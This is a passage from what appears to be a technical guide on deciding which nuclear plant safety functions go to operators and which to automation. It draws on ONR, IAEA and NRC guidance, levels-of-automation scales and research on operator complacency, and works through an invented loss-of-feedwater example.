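| Ease of maintenance | 4 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | 13 | 12 |
| Total with reliability counted three times | 21 | 22 |

A team that had already bought the automatic valve could find a plausible argument for tripling the weight given to reliability. Recording the weights beforehand would make this much harder.

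Some criteria should not be added into a total score. A high score for maintenance cannot make up for a breach of the law, so ONR has dutyholders first use legal requirements, codes and standards to identify the functions that must be automatic, then apply the other criteria to the rest. Adding cost to the total can also mislead, because a cheaper option can win by one point, whereas under ALARP a dutyholder can reject a safer option on cost only if the extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR expects dutyholders to review their criteria periodically as research on people and technology progresses.

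### What has aged in the US guidance

The NRC last revised NUREG-0711 in 2012, but Dickerson and colleagues point out that its section on allocation still rests mainly on NUREG/CR-2623. They analysed 123 sources to learn whether research since 1983 justifies an update.

Dickerson and colleagues find that a choice between "human" and "machine" no longer describes much of the work. A computerised procedure system, for example, may collect and evaluate plant readings while an operator oversees it and makes the decisions. The older methods also have no clear place for passive equipment or the inherent properties of a reactor. After a steam generator tube breaks, natural circulation can carry heat away from the core without a pump or an operator, so it fits neither the human nor the machine column of a capability list. Adaptive allocation, in which the split between people and automation changes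 during operation, is another gap. Existing NRC guidance helps reviewers assess how operators monitor such a system and detect its failures. According to an earlier evaluation they cite, the guidance does not adequately cover what should trigger a change or how the operator's role then shifts.

The literature offers no obvious replacement. About 39 per cent of the sources used qualitative methods, 24 per cent quantitative methods and 27 per cent both, and the quantitative sources were not significantly newer. Few sources mentioned the 1951 list by name. But nearly all those that discussed keeping people involved left decisions to people and routine work to automation, which is close to what the list would suggest. Dickerson and colleagues attribute this to the limited judgement of present automated agents, although they write that such agents now rival or exceed people at some tasks once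 thought uniquely human.

Their review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. To keep the search manageable, they excluded the results for any keyword that returned more than 1,000, and they give function allocation as an example of a topic that large. Checking the reference lists of the papers they had accepted added 44 sources. They could still have missed work that those papers did not cite, so the lack of a ready replacement is less certain than the age of the guidance.

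## Deciding which safety functions must be automatic

Designers first look for a way to remove the hazard. If they can't find one, they look for a passive measure to control it. If there is no suitable measure, they decide whether the safety function must be automatic. The function may depend on people only if it doesn't have to be automatic.

### Removing the hazard or making the function passive

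In the 2014 SAPs, ONR calls a design inherently safe if it avoids a radiological hazard instead of controlling it. For example, a tank for fissile liquid can be so narrow that the liquid cannot sustain a chain reaction, however full the tank gets. Designers can also keep less of a harmful substance, hold it in a safer form, or reduce the energy in the process.

A power reactor cannot avoid decay heat, so someone or something has to remove it, but designers can make the plant respond slowly. ONR wants any failure to leave the plant safer or unaffected and, where this is impossible, wants conditions to worsen only slowly. If the steam generators held twice as much water, they would take about twice as long to boil dry, and a crew might have time for a job that would otherwise have to be automated. Designers can therefore settle some allocations by choosing the size of a vessel, before they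 compare the abilities of people and machines.

Passive measures come next, and ONR treats passivity as a matter of degree in the 2026 draft. A shielding wall needs no power, signal or moving part. Control rods fall under their own weight, but only after something cuts the current that holds them up. They are an example of what ONR calls an actively initiated passive measure, and designers must still decide whether a person or a machine cuts the current.

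### The IAEA's four classes

In its 1992 report, the IAEA proposed four classes for the remaining functions. The last column of the table below shows how they apply to the loss of feedwater.

| Class | What belongs in it | IAEA's nuclear example | In the feedwater event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be automatic | Functions beyond human ability | Reactor protection | Start the backup water supply |
| Better automatic | Functions people could perform, but which are long, dull, risky or need great consistency | Inspecting steam generators, plugging leaking tubes | Regulate the flow for hours |
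| For people | Functions that need flexibility and inference, or that nobody can practically automate | Responding to extreme accidents | Find out why the main pumps failed |
| Shared | Functions that combine both | Automation detects and announces a condition, and the operator decides what to do | Confirm that water is arriving |

Only the first class is absolute, while the others depend on judgement. The IAEA assigns a function to the first class if people could not perform it reliably over the long term and in the worst conditions, for example because of the speed required or the severity of an error. Some mandatory rules only reflect custom, so the IAEA advises designers to find out the reason for each one.

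ONR prefers automatic safety measures even where operators could perform the function, so a British dutyholder must justify assigning a safety function to operators. The justification depends largely on how quickly and reliably the function must be performed and how often the plant needs it.

### Speed

Under principle ERL.3 of the 2014 SAPs, protective action that must be rapid and reliable should start automatically. Principle ESS.8 applies this to fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response within 30 minutes. Safety systems should start automatically in these faults and then perform the safety function without human help. If people must support the system later, ESS.9 calls for evidence that it can run unaided for long enough, about 30 minutes on a power reactor. In the draft, ONR combines these expectations in a single principle, EDS.11. Auxiliary feedwater therefore needs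 an automatic start and enough water for at least the first half hour. ONR also expects the design to prevent operators from cancelling a correct safety action.

According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, the half hour is meant to make designers provide systems large enough to cope without operator action while operators are most likely to make mistakes. Just after a fault begins, operators may be under stress and facing many alarms without yet understanding the situation. The risk of error falls as they gain time to think. The half hour does not come from an analysis of how long operators need, which would vary with the event and the plant.

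The half hour covers noticing the fault, diagnosing it and planning a response. It does not include carrying out the response. To decide whether a safety case can rely on people, analysts start from the moment the operators learn that the plant needs a safety system. They allow 30 minutes, or longer if the crew would need longer to think, and add the time for the task itself. The total must be less than the time available:

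larger of (30 minutes, thinking time) + task time < time available

The table below applies this to three functions from the feedwater event, again with invented figures in minutes.

| Function | Thinking time | Task time | Earliest completion | Time available | Can the safety case rely on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a closed valve in the pump room | 5 | 8 | 38 | 10 | No |
| Start feed and bleed | 15 | 5 | 35 | 30 | No |
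| Replenish the tank | 20 | 60 | 90 | 480 | Yes |

Even without the rule, the crew could not open the valve in time, because 5 and 8 minutes add up to 13 and only 10 are available. But the crew would probably finish feed and bleed in 20 minutes, and only the rule prevents the dutyholder from relying on them to do it.

If the control room sends someone to work elsewhere on the plant, analysts must allow time for communication and travel on top of the half hour. International guidance suggests a minimum of 60 minutes for such jobs, but ONR warns that this may not be enough. The half hour does not restart each time new information arrives, although the crew still needs enough time for each later task.

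Regulators disagree about when the 30 minutes begin. Suppose a slow leak starts at noon, the safety system starts at 12:20, and the operators see the first indication at 12:22. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, counts from the event that causes the fault.

| Where the rule appears | When the 30 minutes begin | Earliest time that people may have to act |
|---|---|---|
| WENRA's reference levels | Initiating event | 12:30 |
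| ONR's 2026 draft | Fault | 12:30 |
| ONR's 2014 SAPs | Start of the safety system | 12:50 |
| ONR's 2024 guide, for modelling the crew's response | Indication to the operators | 12:52 |

In a sudden fault these moments nearly coincide, so the choice between them hardly matters. In the slow leak, however, counting from noon could leave the crew only eight minutes after the first indication before they must act. The draft, if read literally, would therefore protect operators less in faults that develop unseen. Designers would still have to show that the safety system could run for long enough without operator action.

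### Reliability

A slow fault may also need automatic protection if the consequences of failure are serious enough. Suppose a fault occurs once in ten years. If automatic protection fails on one demand in 10,000, the fault goes unprotected once in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ per year). If protection depends instead on an operator who fails one time in 100, the fault goes unprotected once in 1,000 years (10⁻³ per year).

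Whether either figure is acceptable depends on what happens when protection fails. In the draft, ONR sets two levels for accident frequency at a facility, which vary with the radiation dose that someone off the site could receive. ONR considers a frequency above the basic safety level unacceptable. If a credible estimate puts the frequency below the regulatory focus level, inspectors should not seek further improvements. The table gives doses in millisieverts (mSv). People in Britain typically receive two or three a year, mostly from natural sources.

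| Dose off the site | Basic safety level, per year | Regulatory focus level, per year | Automatic protection (10⁻⁵) | Operator (10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 mSv | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | Below both levels | Between the levels |
| 100–1,000 mSv | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | At the focus level | At the safety level |
| Over 1,000 mSv | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | Between the levels | Ten times the safety level |

An operator might therefore be good enough for the smallest of these doses but not for the largest. The comparison also makes both options look better than they are, because the levels cover all of a facility's accidents together and one fault should account for only part of the total. ONR wants the dutyholder to understand and justify any class of accident that contributes about a tenth or more of the overall risk.

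The figure for operator reliability is the least certain. The IAEA notes an argument that data on people, hardware and software differ too much to be combined in one calculation. Even so, for doses over 1,000 mSv, the operator would have to be ten times more reliable than assumed just to reach the basic safety level.

ONR also expects the reliability of a safety measure to match its importance. The draft uses three safety classes, with Class 1 for the principal means of performing the most important functions. A human action belongs to the same class as the measure it supports. If pressing a button were the only way to start auxiliary feedwater, the dutyholder would have to treat the operator's action as part of a Class 1 measure and provide evidence appropriate to that class.

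Automation alone may also be insufficient. For high-hazard facilities, ONR typically expects designers to consider combinations of faults and failures down to a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year. The fault in the example, combined with a failure of its automatic protection, occurs a hundred times more often than that. A second measure that failed once in 100 demands would reduce the frequency to 10⁻⁷ a year. An operator might provide this measure if there were enough time and the equipment used did not share the original failure. The need for a second measure is greater if the automatic protection runs on software, because possible errors in the code limit the reliability that a dutyholder can claim.

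### Frequency

Even people who rarely make mistakes at a task will make many if they do it often enough. Suppose a crane driver makes 1,000 lifts a year and moves a load beyond its safe limit once in every 1,000 lifts, or about once a year. An interlock, which blocks movement beyond the limit, might fail on one demand in 1,000. Fitting one would reduce the frequency of dangerous movements to 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. These figures are illustrative, and a dutyholder would need evidence from its own cranes and drivers.

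A crew with the same error rate that had to start auxiliary feedwater once every five years would make 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 errors a year, or one every 5,000 years. The crane driver makes 5,000 times as many errors because the driver acts 5,000 times as often.

The interlock may still not be enough. Suppose that every dangerous crane movement it fails to stop gives a worker a dose between 200 and 2,000 mSv. In the draft, ONR sets the basic safety level for a single accident of this kind at 10⁻³ a year and the regulatory focus level at 10⁻⁵. The interlock only just reduces the frequency of these accidents to the basic safety level. The dutyholder would have to look for further measures, such as carrying the load closer to the floor so that it has less energy if it falls.

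The calculation also assumes that drivers behave as they did before. If they began to use the interlock as their normal way of stopping the crane, it might have to operate ten times a year instead of once, and dangerous movements would then be ten times as frequent. A dutyholder that automates a frequent task should therefore check how often the interlock operates, as well as whether it passes its tests.

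### What automation costs

Automatic equipment may start when nothing is wrong, which engineers call spurious actuation. Protecting against missed faults can make this more likely. Suppose a level sensor misses low water once in 100 demands and gives a false low reading once in ten years. Designers could fit two sensors and start the pumps when either reads low. If the sensors fail independently, both will miss only once in 10,000 demands, but the pumps will start unnecessarily about every five years. If the pumps start only when both sensors read low, false starts become rare, but the system will miss about two real demands in 100.

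Starting auxiliary feedwater by mistake may cool the reactor too fast, and starting feed and bleed by mistake lets coolant out of the reactor circuit. ONR expects designers to minimise such spurious actuation and analyse its effects. In the draft, it tells them to assume that the fault that caused the spurious actuation has also disabled every other safety function the system provides. A system that performs many functions therefore needs more protection from other systems.

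Extra sensors and pumps can keep a system working when one component fails, but each adds to the testing and repair that automation requires, which creates more chances for error. According to the IAEA, French operators automated the periodic testing of reactor protection to reduce such errors, though the testing equipment must then be shown to be reliable too.

Complexity makes it harder to show that a system will work. ONR wants designers to keep safety systems simple and make their internal faults apparent as soon as they occur. If they cannot, they must show that the complex system is reliable. According to the IAEA, specifications for automatic systems often contain too little detail about abnormal events. The engineers who build the system may then fill the gaps informally, without considering how their choices will affect its behaviour, and in an accident the equipment could follow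 a rule that no safety analyst has examined.

These costs tend to be higher at an existing plant. To fit an automatic valve, workers may have to cut into pipes for new sensors, run cables through the building and complete the job during a planned shutdown. The work also introduces risks, including radiation doses to the workers if the pipes are in a contaminated area.

### When people may act early

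ONR allows exceptions to the 30-minute rule, but it expects more of a new plant than of an existing one. It regards automatic initiation as relevant good practice and expects designers of a new facility to achieve it so far as is reasonably practicable. At an existing facility, inspectors consider each early human action on its merits. The dutyholder has to explain why it cannot reasonably automate the action, and show that the crew can complete it with time to spare while doing all the other work the fault requires.

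According to ONR, the crew needs an unmistakable alarm, a simple action, clear written instructions and feedback that the action has worked. Regular training should concentrate on the decision, because the crew may never have made it outside training and it may be expensive for the company. For example, operators may hesitate to start feed and bleed even when they know the procedure, because it releases reactor water inside the containment and could keep the plant shut for a long time.

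Under some assumptions, leaving feed and bleed to the crew could still be the better choice. Suppose that main feedwater fails once in five years and auxiliary feedwater fails on one demand in 10,000. The plant then needs feed and bleed 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 50,000 years. If the crew fails one time in ten, core damage occurs 2 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. An automatic system that failed once in 1,000 demands would remove almost all of this risk.

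But the automatic system might open the relief valve by mistake once in 500 years. If one in 1,000 of these false openings led to core damage, they would add 0.002 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year and cancel the benefit. If false openings were a hundred times rarer, automation would clearly be safer, and the dutyholder would need to show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit to justify leaving it out.

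The crew missed the rule by five minutes, so this case still needs an exception to it. In probabilistic analysis, which estimates the overall risk, ONR accepts a best estimate of the crew's response, so the analysis would use their expected 20 minutes. Design basis analysis is deliberately more cautious, but under the draft ONR would allow less caution for sequences about as rare as this one. A dutyholder could reasonably argue for the exception, but would need better evidence than these invented figures.

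An exception is easier to justify when the operator is already performing the task. A crane driver who hears an alarm has few possible faults to consider and can make the load safe by stopping the crane. ONR accepts that a safety case might rely on the driver to do this in much less than 30 minutes. At a chemical plant on a nuclear site, the right response may be to evacuate, and the dutyholder can rely on workers doing so in less than 30 minutes if its analysis supports the time.

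Operators may also act early when the safety case does not depend on them. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed, provided they do not impair protection that is working. In the feedwater event, someone should still go to the pump room and open the closed valve, even though the safety case cannot be based on their arriving in time.

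## Choosing how much of a function to automate

Few functions are entirely manual or entirely automatic. An operator who regulates backup water by hand still relies on sensors and motorised valves, and someone still has to set an automatic controller's target. ONR tells inspectors that allocation is not a simple either/or choice. It expects the dutyholder to adopt a framework for describing the options in between, proportionate to what is being designed.

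### Scales of automation

The best-known framework comes from research on remotely controlled underwater equipment. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT described ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer.

1. The person makes every decision, and the computer at most carries it out.
2. The computer works out the options.
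3. The computer works out the options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not perform.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
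9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program calls for a report.
10. The computer also determines whether to do the job at all, and again reports only if its program calls for it.

If the operator does not respond, the automation does nothing at level 5 but carries out the action at level 6. A designer choosing between them should ask which outcome is safer if the operator is busy or has missed the message. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mainly in how much the automation tells the operator afterwards.

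Choi and Kim (2026) note in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* that a single scale cannot describe a system that analyses information automatically but leaves all the action to people. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this limitation by dividing a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The designer sets a level of automation for each stage, then checks the choice against the reliability of the automation, the consequences of a wrong action and the likely effects on the operators. ONR uses the same four stages in functional analysis, but credits them to a 1997 book on aviation automation by Charles Billings.

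The scale that US nuclear reviewers use is also based on Billings's levels. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) adapted his levels to nuclear plants and reduced them to five. The same five appear in the NRC's 2020 *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). ONR's 2023 guide gives seven options of its own, as examples that a dutyholder need not follow. The table shows roughly how the three scales correspond.

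| Arrangement | Ten levels (1978) | Seven UK options | Five US levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides and acts | 1 | Full local manual control; remote manual control | Manual operation |
| Technology amplifies or limits the person's commands | 1 | Remote manual control mediated by technology | Shared operation |
| The computer advises and the person acts | 2–4 | Advisory sequenced automation | Shared operation |
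| A person starts an automatic sequence | 1 | Manually initiated sequenced automation | Operation by consent |
| The computer proposes an action and performs it if the person approves | 5 | Advisory sequenced automation | Operation by consent |
| The computer acts unless someone stops it | 6 | None | Operation by exception |
| The computer acts and reports | 7 | Transparent full-automatic control | Autonomous operation |
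| The computer acts and may not report | 8–10 | Opaque full-automatic control | Autonomous operation |

When an operator presses one button to start a long automatic sequence, the level of automation depends on the scale used. It would be level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the person made the decision. On the NRC's scale it is operation by consent, because the automation acts when an operator directs it to.

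The bottom row needs care in Britain because ONR's guide lists opaque control as an option but later advises that operators should know the automation exists and that it should not fail silently. The two passages are compatible only if the crew knows about the automation in advance and learns promptly when it stops working.

"Operation by exception" is the least settled term. The NRC illustrates it with plant start-up, which some new reactors divide into sequences. Under operation by consent, the automation stops after each sequence so that the operator can check the result and authorise the next one. Under operation by exception, the automation checks the result itself and continues unless it detects something unexpected. Choi and Kim use "exception" for a system that announces each action and performs it unless the operator objects within a set time. The software has to recognise a problem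 in the NRC's example, but the operator has to in Choi and Kim's version, so a specification that contains only the words "by exception" does not establish which of them is responsible.

### Grading the feedwater response

The table below shows how much of each stage is automated for four functions from the loss of feedwater. It shows one reasonable allocation, and a real team would compare several. The leak is in a pipe between the flow meter and a steam generator. Choosing the cooldown path means deciding when to start cooling the plant and how fast.

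| Function | Acquire information | Analyse it | Select the action | Carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the pumps | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Control the water level | Automatic | Automatic | Shared: the operator sets the level, the controller sets the valve | Automatic |
| Diagnose a leak | Shared: sensors, and a worker who goes to look | Shared: the computer ranks possible causes, the crew checks them | Manual: the crew decides which pipe to close off | Manual: an operator closes the valve from the control room |
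| Choose the cooldown path | Shared: plant readings, and a repair estimate by telephone | Automatic: the computer works out the time and water each path needs | Manual: the crew chooses | By consent: the computer runs each stage after approval |

Auxiliary feedwater pumps have to start within a minute, so every stage of starting them is automatic. As a result, operators have no chance to question a false reading before the pumps run, and they are not involved when a pump fails to respond. The NRC recommends alerting operators when automation fails to start, for example with an alarm if an auxiliary feedwater pump has not started within a set time of the signal.

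Automatic level control is steady, but it can hide a leak. The NRC describes a leaking tank whose level looks normal as long as the automation can pump water in faster than it escapes. The same thing could happen here. Suppose the storage tank holds 320 tonnes and the steam generators use 40 tonnes an hour, so the tank should last eight hours. If the pipe leaks another 20 tonnes an hour from the start, the controller opens its valve further, the level in the steam generators stays normal, and the tank runs dry after 5 hours 20 minutes. An operator working the valve by hand would probably have wondered why it had to be so far open. Designers can recover much of that warning with a display that compares the 60 tonnes an hour going in with the 40 tonnes leaving as steam.

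For the diagnosis, designers could go further and let the computer close off the leaking pipe. But if the real fault were in a flow meter, the computer would cut off the water to a healthy steam generator. Leaving the decision to the crew takes longer, but in this example the delay matters little, because ten minutes of thought lets only about three tonnes escape, or one per cent of the tank. The computer's ranking has a drawback too, because a crew may stop looking once the first suggestion seems plausible. Under the guidance in ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), inspectors consider how a system shows the options it rejected, and how its advice might change if data from a missing sensor became available again.

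The cooldown depends on the diagnosis. Suppose the long-term cooling system can take over once the coolant has cooled by 110 °C. If the crew starts at once and cools by 25 °C an hour, this takes 4 hours 24 minutes. If it waits three hours for the main pumps to come back and then cools by 45 °C an hour, it finishes after 5 hours 27 minutes. With eight hours of water both paths work, and waiting offers a chance of returning to power sooner. With the leak, waiting empties the tank seven minutes too early. (Cooling the plant also uses extra water, which the example ignores, so the true margins would be worse.)

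A computer that assumed the normal rate of use would calculate correctly but still make waiting look safe. The crew may know about the leak from the worker in the pipe room before any sensor confirms it, which is a good reason to leave the choice with people. The designer gives up consistency, however, because two crews could choose differently from the same figures.

Once the crew has chosen, the computer can run the cooldown in stages. ONR discusses "assistive systems", which replace or enhance operators' work in detecting faults, diagnosing them and planning a response. Where such a system might affect nuclear safety, ONR prefers that a person initiate or confirm each action the system recommends, rather than that the action start by itself unless someone vetoes it in time. Its seven options do not show this preference. The preference makes sense for the cooldown, because a crew busy with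 the leak could otherwise start a cooldown by failing to answer a message. The pumps come under ONR's separate expectation that safety systems start automatically in fast faults.

### Computerised procedures

Operators already follow written procedures for most of what they do, especially in an emergency. A procedure is a series of checks and actions, so a computer can do anything from showing the text to performing the steps. Choi and Kim divide this range into six levels and match them to the US scale. They focus on small modular reactors, whose designers plan on small crews. They note that the NRC has approved three operators for up to twelve reactors made by the American company NuScale. The middle column below applies their levels to an invented step: "If the tank is below 40 per cent, begin cooldown."

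| Level | What the system does at this step | US level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digitised paper | Displays the words | Manual |
| 2. Aid to cognition | Highlights the step and shows the tank level beside it | Between manual and shared |
| 3. Aid to decisions | Compares the level with 40 per cent and recommends cooldown | Shared |
| 4. Automation by consent | Runs a block of the cooldown after the operator presses "Execute" | Consent |
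| 5. Automation by exception | Announces the block and runs it unless the operator objects in time | Exception |
| 6. Autonomous execution | Selects the procedure, runs it and ends it while the operator watches | Autonomous |

Choi and Kim treat the move from automation level 3 to level 4 as the decisive change, because the system can then act on the plant and the operator goes from controlling the plant to approving the system's actions. They suggest lower levels for emergency procedures, to preserve operators' authority, and higher levels for long routine operations in which operators' attention fades. They have not yet tested the framework with operators.

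An operator's approval protects the plant only if the operator thinks before giving it. The NRC warns that checking steps lose their effect when people perform them unconsciously, as part of the action they are meant to check. It recommends that confirmations draw attention to the goal as well as the action, so "Cool by 25 °C an hour, with five hours of water left?" is a better prompt than "Execute block 3?"

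There is also evidence that operators can lose track of a procedure well before the tipping point. In *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014) describe what Roth and O'Hara observed when a utility introduced computerised emergency procedures. The system retrieved the plant data, worked out the logic of each step and kept track of the crew's place. People still took the control actions, which would put the system at about level 3. On a training simulator, it reduced the work of managing the procedure so much that one person could do it alone. The operators at the control boards acted only when the supervisor asked them to, and in interviews they said they had lost track of the procedure and were unsure what to do. Neither the designers nor the plant staff had expected this. The evidence comes from one system and rests partly on what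 operators felt, but it shows that the six levels, which grade what the system does, don't account for how many people still know where they are in the procedure.

### Do levels help designers?

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that defined levels of autonomy are of little help in design. The board said they focus designers on the computer, when designers should consider how the computer and its operators work together. It also said they imply that a whole system has a single level, although the system performs many functions at once and the division of work changes during a mission. The board recommended stating which cognitive functions people and computers each perform, and when. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied automation in nuclear control rooms, argued for dropping levels from design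 models in *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design* (2018).

Even people who build such scales supply evidence for the objection. Choi and Kim find a scale for whole reactors too coarse for procedure systems because it groups them together near the bottom. Their own framework has four grades each for information, decisions and actions. Of the 64 possible combinations, they define six as levels. Many of the others would make no sense, but the six levels leave out one of the four grades of decision support. O'Hara and colleagues treat level as one of six dimensions of automation. The others are the cognitive function it serves, the process it uses, its modes, its reliability, and whether the division of work with the operator can change. Two controllers could both count as autonomous even if one fails ten times as often as the other. O'Hara and colleagues accept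 that a general description of this kind misses details that matter in a particular system.

The usual reply is that levels give designers names for their options. A team that has considered only a manual cooldown and a fully automatic one can find operation by consent between them on the list. Levels also give an inspector a quick way to ask what a supplier is proposing. ONR defends them on roughly these grounds, saying that they help people understand the human factors problems a design must solve. Designers still need the allocation criteria and experiments comparing levels to decide which level is right for a given function.

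The reply is sound but incomplete. The two sides are closer than they appear, because grading a function stage by stage already does much of what the Defense Science Board asked for. The risk is that a team will write only a level into the specification. "Cooldown by consent" could describe a system that asks for approval once or one that asks before each stage, and it doesn't specify what the plant does if nobody answers. A usable specification would add that the computer asks before every stage, shows the water remaining, holds the temperature steady while it waits, and sounds an alarm after five minutes without a reply.

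## Keeping operators informed and engaged

The operator who hears that alarm has to decide whether the cooldown should continue, perhaps after hours without having to intervene. In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues warned against relying on people in this position. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained in detail why doing so goes wrong. Bainbridge defined an irony as an outcome directly opposite to what one might expect. Her main example is that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, then leave them to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, two tasks that automation makes people worse at.

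### How the person taking over loses ground

Controlling the water level in a steam generator by hand is difficult because cold water shrinks the steam bubbles inside, so the level reading may fall at first when the operator adds water. A novice adds still more and overshoots. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators make few adjustments and bring a process smoothly to its new level, but this skill fades without use. An operator who once controlled the level by hand may therefore be inexperienced again after years of watching an automatic controller. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether a swing in the level comes from a plant fault or a clumsy adjustment.

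Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, most of whom have since retired, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to learn this. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on whatever the first few displays show.

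Continuous monitoring would help, but people do it badly. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, which raises the question of who will notice a faulty alarm. Even an attentive operator cannot check each decision of a computer that works faster and uses more data, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that if designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the decision, they have given the human monitor an impossible task.

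She based her argument on earlier studies and experience of process plants, and reported no new experiment. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist.

Trust in automation also makes it harder to keep operators engaged. Parasuraman and Riley call relying too heavily on automation "misuse", and they list workload and the automation's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the empirical studies and explained two kinds of error in terms of attention. Complacency means checking the automation too little to catch its failures, and it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Automation bias means giving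 a decision aid's output too much weight relative to other evidence.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish complacency from automation bias by the type of failure. In the feedwater event, the crew would show complacency if the leak-detection software missed a leak and they were too busy with other alarms to notice that the tank was emptying too fast. They would show automation bias if the software named the wrong pipe and they closed it off without checking.

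Parasuraman and Manzey found both errors in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice or training did not eliminate them. Instructing operators to stay vigilant is therefore a weak safeguard. It also conflicts with the good reason busy operators have to look least often at equipment that has never failed.

All these weaknesses affect the operator at once when the automation fails. Something is probably wrong with the plant as well, so in Bainbridge's view the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, but is likely to have neither.

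### Six principles for automated functions

ONR gives inspectors six principles for automated functions in its 2023 guide, credited to Billings's book on aviation and offered as examples.

Automation should be comprehensible and explainable. In its 2025 guide on interfaces, ONR distinguishes a transparent system, whose output someone can verify independently, from an explainable one, which can communicate its reasons in terms the user understands. For a level controller, the designer might display the target, the measured level, the flows in and out, and the reason for the valve's last movement. Where operators must follow the computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge says it should also use methods and work at a pace that people can follow, even if another method is technically more efficient. To check whether a design meets the principle, an inspector could stop a simulator exercise and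 ask the operators why the valve has just moved. They should be able to answer without the software engineer's help.

Operators should stay in command where practicable. The designer lets them set targets, choose between options and take manual control, and tells them when they can safely return control to the automation. ONR points out that a system may trip when automatic control resumes if it lacks enough valid data. The inspector can compare the effort needed to accept a computer's recommendation with the effort needed to reject it. The operator is in command mostly in name if accepting takes one press but rejecting means clearing four warnings.

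Automation should not reduce the situation awareness of individual operators or of the crew as a whole. Shared awareness can suffer because operators who once looked at the same wall of instruments may now each have a separate screen. A designer can restore a common view with a large display of the main plant readings and what the automation is doing. To test situation awareness, an inspector could ask the dutyholder to pause an exercise, blank the screens and have each operator write down the water level, whether it is rising or falling, and what the automation will do next. Wrong or conflicting answers would show that the displays are not keeping the crew informed.

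Operators should be able to tell when automation acts and when it fails. For safety systems, ONR expects in the 2026 draft that operators will have direct confirmation that a demand has arisen and that the system has operated fully and correctly, preferably from the system performing the action. A light that shows only that a pump was ordered to start is poor confirmation, because the pump may not have started. Designers should not give every event an alarm, though, because too many flashing lights confuse people. Routine actions can go on a status display. An inspector can check the failure analysis for faults that no alarm or display would reveal, or ask for a test of how long the crew takes to notice a disconnected sensor.

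Designers must assume that operators will come to rely on reliable automation, and the safety case is a good place to check whether they have. Suppose a controller fails once in 1,000 demands and analysts assume that a watching operator misses one failure in ten. Together they would fail once in 10,000 demands. If the operator has come to trust the controller after years of good service and misses half the failures, the combined figure is once in 2,000, five times worse. In the draft, ONR expects analysts to assess this kind of dependency between people and systems. To allow for reliance, designers should provide an independent alarm and keep operators familiar with the backup equipment through frequent tasks or exercises. A procedural step with no more detail than "monitor the controller" suggests that the designer has done neither.

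Automation should fail gracefully where practicable, by which ONR means that there is a clear indication of the failure and enough time for someone to step in and maintain the function. This is compatible with Bainbridge's advice that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She was objecting to performance that declines too gradually for anyone to notice, especially when a controller compensates for a fault until it no longer can. A good design therefore indicates the failure at once and delays its consequences. An inspector can check this by comparing the time people need with the time available.

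### How long a takeover takes

Under the draft EHF.2, designers should allow time for operators to regain situation awareness. The 2025 guide goes further for systems that help operators with diagnosis and planning, stating that operators should not have to respond rapidly when these systems fail.

The example below uses invented figures. A reactor is raising power when the controller for one steam generator freezes, so the water valve stays where it was while more steam leaves. The water level starts at 50 per cent. A low-level alarm sounds at 45 per cent, and the protection system shuts the reactor down at 25 per cent. The level falls by 1 percentage point a minute in the slow case and 2.5 in the fast case. The last column shows the case with an added alarm that detects the frozen controller directly. Times are in minutes after the failure.

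| Event | Slow fall, level alarm | Fast fall, level alarm | Fast fall, controller alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm sounds | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Orientation complete | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Diagnosis complete | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| Action complete | 20 | 17 | 12 |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody has restored the flow | 25 | 10 | 10 |

The operator takes four minutes to leave other work, find the right display and see what the level is doing. Determining whether the cause is a frozen controller, a stuck valve, a leak or a false reading then takes eight minutes with the level alarm, or four with an alarm specific to the controller. Opening the valve by hand and steadying the flow takes three more minutes.

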